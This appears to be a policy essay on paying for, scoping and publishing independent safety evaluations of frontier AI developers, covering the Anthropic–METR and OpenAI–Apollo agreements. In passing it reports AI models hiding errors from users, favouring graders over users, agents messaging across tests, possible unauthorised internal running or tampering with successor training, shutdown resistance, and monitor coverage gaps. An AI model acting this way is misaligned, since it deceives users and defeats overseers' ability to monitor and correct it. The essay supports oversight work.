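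The old reports were often false. For particulates, the fine dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the legal limit, but repeat measurements found only 19% there. Under the new system, auditors reported 39% in the band and repeat measurements found 14%. IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* describes the new reports as statistically equal to the truth, but the particulate readings suggest that some reports still understated pollution.

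J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, across all the pollutants. The plants also cut their emissions by 28%, and most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that gives neither the regulator nor the auditor any say in who audits whom.

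Duflo and colleagues also tested more frequent inspections. In a larger sample, they raised official inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year at a random half of the plants. The regulator issued more than twice as many citations to those plants, but costly penalties didn't rise significantly, and measured air and water pollution didn't fall significantly. These preliminary results suggest that putting more evaluators inside a developer may achieve little if their findings have no consequences.

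### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

An evaluator whom a developer chooses and pays has the same central incentive as Gujarat's auditors, because it can lose the work by displeasing the developer. The experiment also shows that certification and a limit on long relationships may not be enough to offset this incentive, which is a problem for schemes that rely on government licences. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verification organisations, told CNBC that government oversight is needed to stop evaluators "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep developers' business. Some oversight is probably better than none, but many of Gujarat's auditors falsified reports even though they could lose their licences.

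Other parts of the experiment carry over less well to AI. Every plant had a numerical pollution limit, and a second team could measure the same chimney with standard equipment. Two honest teams testing an AI model may choose different methods and disagree about what the results mean. Back-checks would still catch an evaluator that had skipped its tests or misreported the scores. They are also easier in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model for a second team to test months later, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day.

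Random assignment also works best with large numbers. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors, while there are only a few frontier developers. Evaluators also specialise, so one that works on biology can't replace one that works on computer security. A lottery could still choose between two qualified biology evaluators, which would stop the developer from picking the more lenient one. Confidentiality is another obstacle. Reuters reports that developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If such a rule covered whole organisations rather than individuals, each evaluator would have to rely on one client.

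Duflo and colleagues doubted that Gujarat's largest plants needed the reform as much as other plants did. Large, mostly non-profit institutions audited the largest plants, and the researchers thought these auditors had stronger reputations to protect and less reason to distort results to win business. METR resembles these institutions more than it resembles the small private firms in the experiment.

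There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results. A dependent evaluator is more likely to ask narrower questions or describe a worrying result gently, and a back-check of the scores would miss both. So although the Gujarat experiment strongly supports taking the choice and payment of evaluators away from the companies they review, its 80% figure isn't a forecast for AI. The researchers also introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so we can't tell how much a lab would gain by copying only one.

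### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Example or proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Accenture at Anthropic | A harsh evaluator may lose the client |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund | Koivula and Tlaie's plan | The companies may control the fund or stop contributing |
| Philanthropists | The evaluator offers and the developer accepts | METR | Donations are unpredictable, and donors may own shares in developers |
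| Government | A public agency | UK AISI | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| A liability insurer | The insurer | AI Frontiers' proposal | The worst accidents may cost more than the insurer has |

Direct payment is the quickest to arrange, and Anthropic defends it for that reason. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company's announcement also says funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. Until such a source exists, Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. That seems reasonable as a temporary measure, but a company that benefits from choosing its evaluator has little reason to hurry towards a system that removes that choice.

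Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund comes closest to the Gujarat design. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualified, and select and pay the assessors. It would rotate assessors who worked with only one company and give them a protected way to report interference. If six companies joined, the fund would have $60 million to $300 million.

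The plan would start with voluntary contributions, so a company that disliked the fund's choices could leave. A government could prevent this by making the contributions compulsory. Similarly, plants in Gujarat must pay a fixed amount for their audits but don't choose the auditors. Developers would still pay for the evaluations, which seems fair, but could no longer reward a friendly report.

Philanthropy has paid for much of the field so far. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects, raised about $38 million for work by METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of that went to METR (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). Koivula and Tlaie consider such money too unpredictable to support a whole industry.

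Philanthropy may also become less independent as developers grow richer. Some of the shares that Anthropic's staff have pledged to charity could end up paying for AI safety work. A charity that holds Anthropic shares would lose money if a report it had funded lowered their price. METR's ban on money from companies and executives is a good start, but an evaluator should also say whether it accepts donations from developers' ordinary employees and early investors.

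Government funding removes the commercial conflict of interest, and a public agency can keep testing a company after embarrassing it. But the funding creates a political conflict, because a government that wants its national companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome findings that slow them down. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Taxpayers fund UK AISI, and a future government could cut its budget or change its priorities. A multi-year levy that paid evaluators automatically would protect them better than an annual grant.

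### Should insurers do it?

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, proposes replacing developer-paid verification with compulsory liability insurance. It argues that developers would typically choose and pay licensed verification organisations, which would therefore compete for the developers' approval. Supporters of these organisations hope that competition will produce better standards. In Gujarat, however, competition between auditors had roughly the effect the essay describes, pushing prices below the cost of an honest audit.

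An insurer has a different incentive because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. Before setting a price, it would want to know whether a model could help criminals or escape control, so it would probably send its own experts. A developer with poor safeguards would pay more for cover or fail to get any. Insurers have a long record of this kind of work. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, a type of inspection body that now tests products ranging from cars to medical devices.

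But boilers exploded one at a time and fairly often, so insurers could learn from past accidents and survive the next one. Koivula and Tlaie, who favour insurance incentives, admit that such incentives are harder to create for AI because its risks may be systemic and global. They also say that insurance needs strong liability laws. If courts wouldn't make a developer pay for the harm its model caused, the developer's insurer would have little to lose and little reason to inspect.

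The worst accidents pose an even bigger problem because the damage can far exceed what the insurer has to pay. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and an accident with a 1% chance each year would cause $100 billion of damage. The insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year, while society's is $1 billion. Better evaluation that halved the chance would save the insurer $5 million a year and society $500 million. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $5 million a year on that evaluation, even if spending $50 million a year would be excellent value for everyone else.

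A law could require more cover, but only as much as insurers will offer, and Anthropic warned in its filing for its stock market listing that it might be unable to insure against a catastrophic incident. Governments have partly solved the same problem for nuclear power. American reactor owners must buy private insurance and also contribute to a shared second layer if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, so each owner has a reason to care about the others' safety. A similar scheme for AI might improve on leaving developers to hire their own verifiers, especially for frequent harms such as fraud and data breaches. For rare disasters, insurers would probably still spend too little on evaluation, so a public or pooled fund would have to pay for the rest.

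### Budgets and dependence on one client

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, an average of at least $200 million a year each. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. At $200 million a year, Anthropic would spend nearly 15 times what METR received in 2024 and almost three times METR's recent commitments.

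These sums measure different things. METR's donors may pay their commitments over several years, so doubling $71 million is not a reliable way to estimate its annual budget. Anthropic's $1 billion is an expected investment in capacity, which could include tools, training and evaluation fees. The gap is still large enough to affect the field. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and a well-funded competitor could offer many of them much higher salaries.

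Commercial evaluators are growing as well. Vals AI, which tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, has gone from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investors' money can make an evaluator less dependent on its clients for a while, but investors will eventually want profits, which may have to come from the developers it tests.

The simplest measure of dependence is the share of an evaluator's annual income that comes from one developer. Suppose an evaluator receives $4 million a year in fees from developer A, $1 million in fees from developer B and $5 million in donations. Its direct dependence on A is 40%. If half of the donations come from A's employees and early investors, including that half raises the figure to 65%. Free computing and other contracts with A belong in the calculation too.

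It also matters how long the evaluator could survive without the client. If this evaluator spends $9 million a year and A stops paying fees, its income falls to $6 million, leaving a shortfall of $3 million a year. With $2 million in reserve, it has eight months to find other work. With $9 million, it could last three years and would find it much easier to publish bad news.

For a large firm, the calculation of how much income comes from one client has to cover the unit that does the work as well as the whole company. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic paid it the full $200 million a year in fees, that would be less than 0.3% of its revenue. But if its unit Faculty had an income of $300 million including those fees, two-thirds would come from Anthropic. The people who write the reports would then depend heavily on Anthropic.

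A useful benchmark is the international ethics code for accountants, which requires extra safeguards when a listed client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from six frontier developers would get 16.7% from each, so it would exceed that threshold with every client. There are too few developers for an evaluator to become independent just by adding customers, so it needs some income from elsewhere. This is another argument for pooled or public money.

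### Terms a new lab can set now

A new lab can't create a national levy, but it can copy parts of the Gujarat design in its first contract. Before its first large training run, the lab that raised $3 billion could place $12 million, or 0.4% of that money, in an account that management can't draw on. The safety committee would choose the evaluators and pay them a fixed fee for two years, and nobody could cancel the contract because of their findings.

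About $2 million of this could pay a second team to repeat a random sample of the tests. In Gujarat, back-checks cost about $180 a plant, nearly a fifth of the audit fee, and $2 million would be a similar share of the remaining $10 million. The first evaluators shouldn't know in advance which tests the second team will repeat.

The contract can also require evaluators to disclose any shares they hold in AI developers, and bar anyone who evaluates the lab's models from taking a job at the lab for a year afterwards. If two evaluators are equally competent, the committee could draw lots between them. If only one is competent, the committee should hire it, publish its links to the lab, and spend more on the second team.

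## Agreeing on access, staff contact and publication

Once a lab has chosen its evaluators and agreed on their fee, the two sides have to agree on what the evaluators can see, for how long, whom they can question and what they may publish. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful baseline. METR could publish it only with OpenAI's approval. Under terms like these, an evaluator can learn a great deal but publish only what the company approves.

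The terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* were slightly looser. METR wrote a private report for each participating company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. In October Anthropic gave up its veto over the findings of METR's embedded team, and in November OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publish its own conclusions. Both companies kept the right to remove some information.

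### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

An evaluator who can only send prompts to a finished model and read its answers can show that the model is able to do something dangerous. But if the model behaves well, the evaluator can't tell whether it is safe, whether a filter blocked the bad answers, or whether it detected the test. Access to a version without safeguards helps the evaluator tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are suppressing it. The raw chain of thought may also show whether the model detected the test.

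Testing only the finished model still misses problems that arise during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble began much earlier. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An evaluator who tests several checkpoints can find out when a behaviour appeared and whether it is getting worse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the organisation's work with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning goes on, a trend that testing the last checkpoint alone could not show.

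Evaluators usually can't tell from checkpoints why a behaviour appeared. They also need the training data, the code and the rewards that the model received. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, which tests whether models resist being shut down, says only such access can establish whether a developer trained a model to do well on a shutdown test. A model trained on the test could pass it without being any safer.

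UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, had begun leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. An outsider with the training records could check how often this happened and whether the rewards had encouraged it, while one with only the released model would have to rely on OpenAI's account.

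Evaluators can also study the numbers inside a model as it works, which is called interpretability research. This helps because a model might not write down everything that influences its behaviour. The methods are still new, so an evaluator should treat a worrying internal signal as a reason to run more tests rather than as proof of bad intent.

Even complete access to a model would not show evaluators how the company uses it. Apollo Research warns that, long before release, a misaligned model could start running inside the company without permission or tamper with its successor's training. To find out whether this has happened, evaluators need records of internal use and of the alerts that the company's monitors raised. They also need to check which activities the monitors cover, since the OpenAI monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging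 Face attack.

Finally, an evaluator needs contact with staff, because records contain only what somebody thought to log. OpenAI's employees noticed in May that agents from separate tests were exchanging messages, but didn't understand what this meant. An evaluator who read the team's messages might also have learned of it in May. They might have missed its importance too, but they could have asked about it.

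Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies this reasoning to subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. Apollo Research thinks a developer should be able to support four claims before it continues:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
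- Strong tests do not find a tendency towards subversion.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
- The company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

An evaluator with access only to the finished model can examine the claim about tests but can say little about the other three. Evaluators should therefore report which claims they had enough access to check, because readers may otherwise take a good test result as support for all four.

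### The two agreements compared

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table draws on terms that Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research have published. It also draws on reporting by Reuters, Clubic, UA.News and NPR (carried by Boise State Public Radio), on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and on the passages from the OpenAI agreements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Much of the OpenAI column describes Apollo Research's agreement, because Apollo Research has published more of its terms than the other three.

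| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six METR staff; no fixed term reported | Apollo: six staff for four months. METR: a first phase on one training run |
| Models and checkpoints | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Apollo: selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints. METR: samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: models OpenAI has approved |
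| Code and training data | Internal systems on the same basis, apart from model architecture | Apollo: relevant code, datasets, rewards and reasoning records |
| Internal messages | Not among the reported exclusions | No access to the company's Slack, according to a critic |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo and Transluce: staff OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
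| Excluded material | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Apollo: anything outside the agreed claims, models and dates; OpenAI can also withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Redaction rights | Narrow categories agreed in advance; no veto over findings | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
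| Attestation | None reported | Apollo needs one to publish what staff say, unless it can establish the fact independently |
| Disputes | METR can publicly challenge a redaction | A protocol on oversight and dispute resolution |
| Cooling-off periods | None reported | A protocol on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |
| Saying what it could not check | METR can criticise redactions without revealing their content | Apollo can publish the conditions and limits of its work, including questions it could not assess |

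The biggest difference is that METR can by default see what Anthropic's risk assessors see, apart from excluded categories, whereas OpenAI gives its evaluators access "based on what each evaluation needs". Suppose an evaluator reading a monitoring record finds a reference to a strange event in an unrelated test. METR should normally be able to open the records of that test at Anthropic, but an evaluator at OpenAI would first have to ask for a wider scope. OpenAI may well agree, since its protocols cover "scoping and iteration", but the evaluator has to explain its suspicion to the company before investigating.

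With a narrow scope, the evaluator knows what it has to answer, the company can prepare the right records, and readers can judge whether the work supports the conclusion. A team of six with access to everything could easily spend months reading without finishing an assessment. But a scope agreed in advance is least useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to look for, and most of the failures of summer 2026 were of that kind.

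OpenAI's four evaluators have different jobs. Apollo Research will examine the four claims about subversion in two stages and publish a report on each stage. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

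Goodfire's work is harder to classify as oversight. Its researchers will study the internals of models during training and help debug them. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The project may make OpenAI's models safer, but a founder copying the arrangement should count it as technical help and find someone else to do the outside review.

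### How much six people can check

Before these agreements, outside investigators had little time inside a developer. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days at OpenAI's offices at first, and six in total after being invited back twice. If all three attended every day, they had 18 working days between them. Six people from Apollo Research working for four months will have about 500 working days.

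Even that may not be enough. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In his experience, two security auditors find real problems in the areas they reach but have to leave the rest unchecked. He thinks the number of embedded staff should grow as models become more capable, and that readers should treat METR's findings as results from a pilot.

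A rough calculation supports his concern. Reinforcement learning produces huge numbers of rollouts, which are records of a model attempting a task. If the model tries to deceive its developer in one of every 100,000 rollouts, an evaluator would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Six people who each read 100 a day would need 500 working days. In four months they could read about 50,000, which would give them a 40% chance.

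Evaluators can improve these odds by searching for suspicious words or starting with the rollouts that monitors flagged, but they may then miss cases that look innocent. They can also have AI agents do the reading. The Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on agents because there was so much material, but said the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

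The agreement has to settle which AI tools the evaluators can use. If they are investigating an OpenAI model and use that same model to search OpenAI's records, it may overlook or conceal its own misbehaviour. A rival's model would avoid that problem, but the evaluators would have to send OpenAI's secrets to the rival's servers. A sensible compromise is to run an open-weight model on OpenAI's machines and have people check a random sample of the records it dismisses.

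### Talking to employees

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She said only two of the four evaluators at OpenAI seemed able to talk to staff. Under Apollo Research's agreement, OpenAI picks which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

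This rule protects OpenAI from casual leaks, and it may also prevent misunderstandings, since someone in another department can easily be wrong about how a safety test works. But an employee who thinks management is hiding a problem has to let management know before explaining it to the evaluator. The staff OpenAI selects may be candid, but they are unlikely to include everyone who disagrees with the company. Employees may also be cautious because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October over their handling of sensitive information, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports.

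OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It also has a process for giving evaluators formal statements, called attestations, about things they have learned informally. Under Apollo Research's agreement, these attestations determine how far Apollo can use what staff tell it.

Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo Research that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo can find the gap in the monitoring logs, it has established the fact independently and can publish it, subject to redaction. If the logs don't settle the question, Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation and report the gap if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can say that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and how this limits its conclusions.

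Attestation makes a company responsible for the facts it confirms, and a false statement signed by an official is more serious than a careless spoken remark. It works badly for evidence that management would prefer not to confirm. A request can also expose the source if only one or two of the approved employees could have known about the monitor. Evaluators can reduce this risk by checking the records first and by asking for attestations in batches that include several routine facts alongside the sensitive one.

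METR proposed a different protection the day before Anthropic announced their agreement. According to Reuters, it wants developers to allow private interviews with staff. An employee could then describe a problem without a manager in the room. The evaluator would still need to check what the employee said, but could look for relevant documents. A contract should allow private interviews even if it restricts publishing them. It should also protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions honestly, because otherwise they take a risk whenever their answer is unwelcome.

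### Redactions and missing evidence

A redaction right lets a developer remove specified kinds of information from an evaluator's report before publication. The evaluator has still seen that information and can let it influence the conclusion. A right to withhold material from the evaluator is different, because the evaluator may not know that the material exists.

Under the published terms of its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from the report, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Accounts of the agreement can leave this limit unclear. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, emphasises the company's power to withhold information and choose staff contacts. OpenAI does have those powers over Apollo Research's access, but UA.News reports that it agreed not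 to withhold data merely because the data might embarrass it.

This improves on the approval that METR needed in June, but much of the most embarrassing evidence will also be confidential. If a training method rewarded a model for lying, its details would be both damaging and a trade secret. OpenAI could legitimately redact them on grounds of confidentiality, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the real reason was embarrassment. Anthropic's agreement with METR limits redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance, so the two sides can argue about whether a passage belongs to a category without guessing at motives.

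Anthropic had a broader right to redact under a separate agreement for an earlier project, METR's November report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to put it together.

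That uncertainty makes the redactions a bigger problem. If the hidden evidence had been clear, readers could have relied on METR's summary with some confidence. Because it was ambiguous, other researchers might have reached a different conclusion, but they can't examine it themselves. The report's main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, is therefore difficult for anyone else to verify.

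Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If rivals went faster, the risks that worried METR would grow. The argument is plausible, but it also supports the decision that best protects Anthropic's business. Labeling each redaction, for example as "security" or "commercial", would let readers see how much was removed for each reason.

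It is worth giving evaluators the right to describe what evidence was withheld, even when the evidence itself stays secret. Without this right, an evaluator who saw very little and one who saw almost everything could publish reports that look the same. Apollo Research calls this kind of disclosure "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its pilot. If its report says that OpenAI withheld records for a third of the tests, or declined four out of five attestations, readers can give the conclusion less weight. The company also has to consider how such numbers will look before it refuses a request.

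### Anthropic's tiers for other evaluators

Anthropic places evaluators in three tiers with different terms. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations with the access Anthropic chooses, and need its approval to publish. In that respect their position resembles METR's at OpenAI in June. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, and for now METR is the only organisation in it.

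SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights. Faculty, the part of Accenture that Anthropic pays for evaluations, is also at an early stage, with narrower rights than METR's. New partners start with limited access so that Anthropic can see whether they keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

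A company can reasonably try out a new evaluator before showing it everything. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports when it entered the top tier. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator in the lowest tier may avoid upsetting the company just when the evaluator most needs to show its independence. Published criteria and a fixed date for the decision would reduce this problem, as would a rule that the safety committee makes the decision instead of the managers whose work the evaluator reviews.

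The lowest tier also suits biology poorly. The details of a biological test are among the strongest candidates for secrecy because they could help someone build a weapon. But narrow redaction categories would be enough to protect them, and SecureBio could still publish an overall judgment on the risk. A company doesn't need the power to approve that judgment in order to keep a protocol secret.

### Whether this is "employee-like" access

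In September, Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as covering training, evaluation and deployment. "Employee-like access" needs a more exact definition, since employees of the same company can have very different levels of access. METR suggested a good one in October, saying that evaluators should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones). METR included training code and the company's simulation tools in this access.

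Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to meeting this test, because METR can use roughly the same internal systems as the staff who do similar work. The agreement excludes customer data and legal advice, but this doesn't matter much because many employees can't see those either. It also excludes model architecture, which is more important because a model's design can affect how well anyone can monitor its reasoning. Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR would therefore depend on Anthropic's judgment of the stakes.

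OpenAI's agreements fall well short of the test. METR's alignment work covers one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote is less than METR proposed in October. Apollo Research can speak freely only to approved employees. Von Arx asked NPR's audience to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and had no Slack. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves each member of an evaluator's team, and argues that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated has the final say over its scope.

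OpenAI's main reply is that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. She said these were chosen because they matter most for checking safety claims. OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord.

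That last point is probably correct, because the Accord promised an independent auditor or evaluator and did not require employee-like access. Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi, accepts that OpenAI may be meeting the Accord, but says Altman's personal promise on 12 September went much further. He is glad that credible organisations are doing valuable work at OpenAI, and hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to the promise. His view of the present terms seems fair. Four evaluators with different skills may well find more than one would, and Apollo Research has a strong right to explain its limits. But each evaluator has a narrow view, so together they could still miss important problems that an employee could see.

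### Keeping secrets without hiding the findings

Developers limit access to keep useful details from criminals and rivals, and because they fear theft. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any safeguards, and every extra person with access increases the danger. According to Clubic, Anthropic also worries about revealing its architecture, because people who evaluate its models may also work for other companies.

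Most of the security problem has technical solutions. An evaluator can test a checkpoint by sending it questions, without holding a copy of the weights, which is how UA.News describes part of Apollo Research's access. Interpretability researchers can run their programs on the developer's machines and take away only the results. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, and METR's team at Anthropic uses company hardware, which lets the company record who opened which file. Management could use such logs to see which suspicions the evaluators are pursuing, so the security team should keep the logs and open them only if there is evidence of a leak.

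Contracts are also needed to address the worry about rivals. METR's embedded staff have signed binding agreements and work apart from the rest of the organisation, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see their work. A cooling-off period goes further by making people wait before they work for, or evaluate, a competitor. This protects secrets while they are still valuable, but it makes many evaluators unavailable when they are already scarce.

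If a developer always has six embedded evaluators, and each stays for four months and then must wait six months before entering any developer, it needs a pool of 15 people, because each person can do embedded work for only four months out of every ten. Three developers would need 45, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A waiting period that applied only to people who had seen the most sensitive training methods would be easier to staff and would still protect most of the information rivals want.

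*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication. Similarly, security researchers have long told companies about flaws privately and published after a fixed period, often 90 days, so that the company can repair the flaw before attackers learn about it.

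A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, such as a way to switch off a model's safeguards. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company's risk report was wrong or that its monitors missed a class of tests, unless publication would show attackers where the weaknesses are. If major models come out about every 110 days, a report held for 90 days after a model's release appears only about three weeks before the next one. The contract should therefore allow a delay only for exploitable flaws, and the rest of the report should be published on time.

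Someone also has to settle disagreements about redactions. METR's remedy at Anthropic is public criticism, which has some force, but METR can't explain to readers why a passage matters without revealing what it says. A neutral referee, such as a retired judge or a security-cleared scientist, could read the passage in full. The lab and the evaluator could choose the referee together before the work starts. The lab would have ten days to mark passages and name the category for each, the evaluator would have five days to object, and the referee would have ten days to rule. The report would then be published on day 25, with any unresolved passage blacked out and marked as disputed.

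Some evidence will be too sensitive to publish under any arrangement. The evaluator can put it in a second, unredacted report for the safety committee, and for a government agency if the law or the contract allows. In the public version, the evaluator would disclose that this fuller report exists and whether it supports the same conclusion. This is probably the most useful clause for a new lab whose value may lie mostly in one good idea, because the founders can protect that idea while the committee still sees the full evidence.

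## Why companies resist outside review

Good contract terms help only if a company agrees to them, and so far every developer has limited outside review in some way. Some commission no outside tests, some insist on approving what evaluators publish, and some lobby against audit laws. Founder control, investors, staff shares, competition, lawsuits, trade secrets and large parent companies could each explain this. Each explanation predicts which companies should resist most, so we can test it against what companies have done.

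### How nine developers compare

The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven experts graded it. The table combines that evidence with the companies' disclosures about their ownership. The whistleblower score is an average over 29 features of a company's policy.

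| Developer | Who controls it | Outside testers of its flagship model before release | What the testers could publish | Whistleblower policy, out of 10 | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with a trust that elects three directors | UK AISI | Their findings, after company review and possible redaction | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Pre-release findings after review; tests of the released model freely | 5.4 | C |
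| Google DeepMind | Google | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | The company published its own summary | 5.6 | C- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular | Not disclosed | 4.7 | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba | None disclosed | | 0.5 | D- |
| xAI | SpaceX, and through it Elon Musk | None disclosed | | 1.0 | F |
| Mistral | Founders and private investors | None disclosed | | 0.5 | F |
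| DeepSeek | Its founder | None disclosed | | 0.0 | F |
| Z.ai | Founders and outside shareholders | None | | 0.0 | F |

The grades need some caution. The institute relies mostly on public information, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly. It also gives companies credit for answering its survey, and four of the nine didn't. The evidence ends a month before the Hugging Face attack, so the grades don't reflect the evaluators who have since moved into Anthropic and OpenAI.

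The top four companies are clearly ahead of the other five, but the order among those four depends on the measure. Anthropic has the best governance grade, yet it named only one outside tester for Claude Opus 4.7, while Meta named eight for Muse Spark. One of those eight was Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. Meta also finished its outside tests before using the model widely inside the company, whereas OpenAI finished outside tests of its own model after it had begun such use.

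### Founders, parent companies and trade secrets

Founder control seems to magnify whatever the founders already think of outside review. If a founder with most of the votes turns an evaluator away, nobody inside the company can overrule the decision. That suggests founder-controlled companies should be the most closed, and xAI fits this well. Meta fits on its governance grade but not on its use of eight testers. Anthropic fits worst, because it gave METR more access than any rival has given an evaluator, and it did so in the same autumn that its founders took majority control of the votes.

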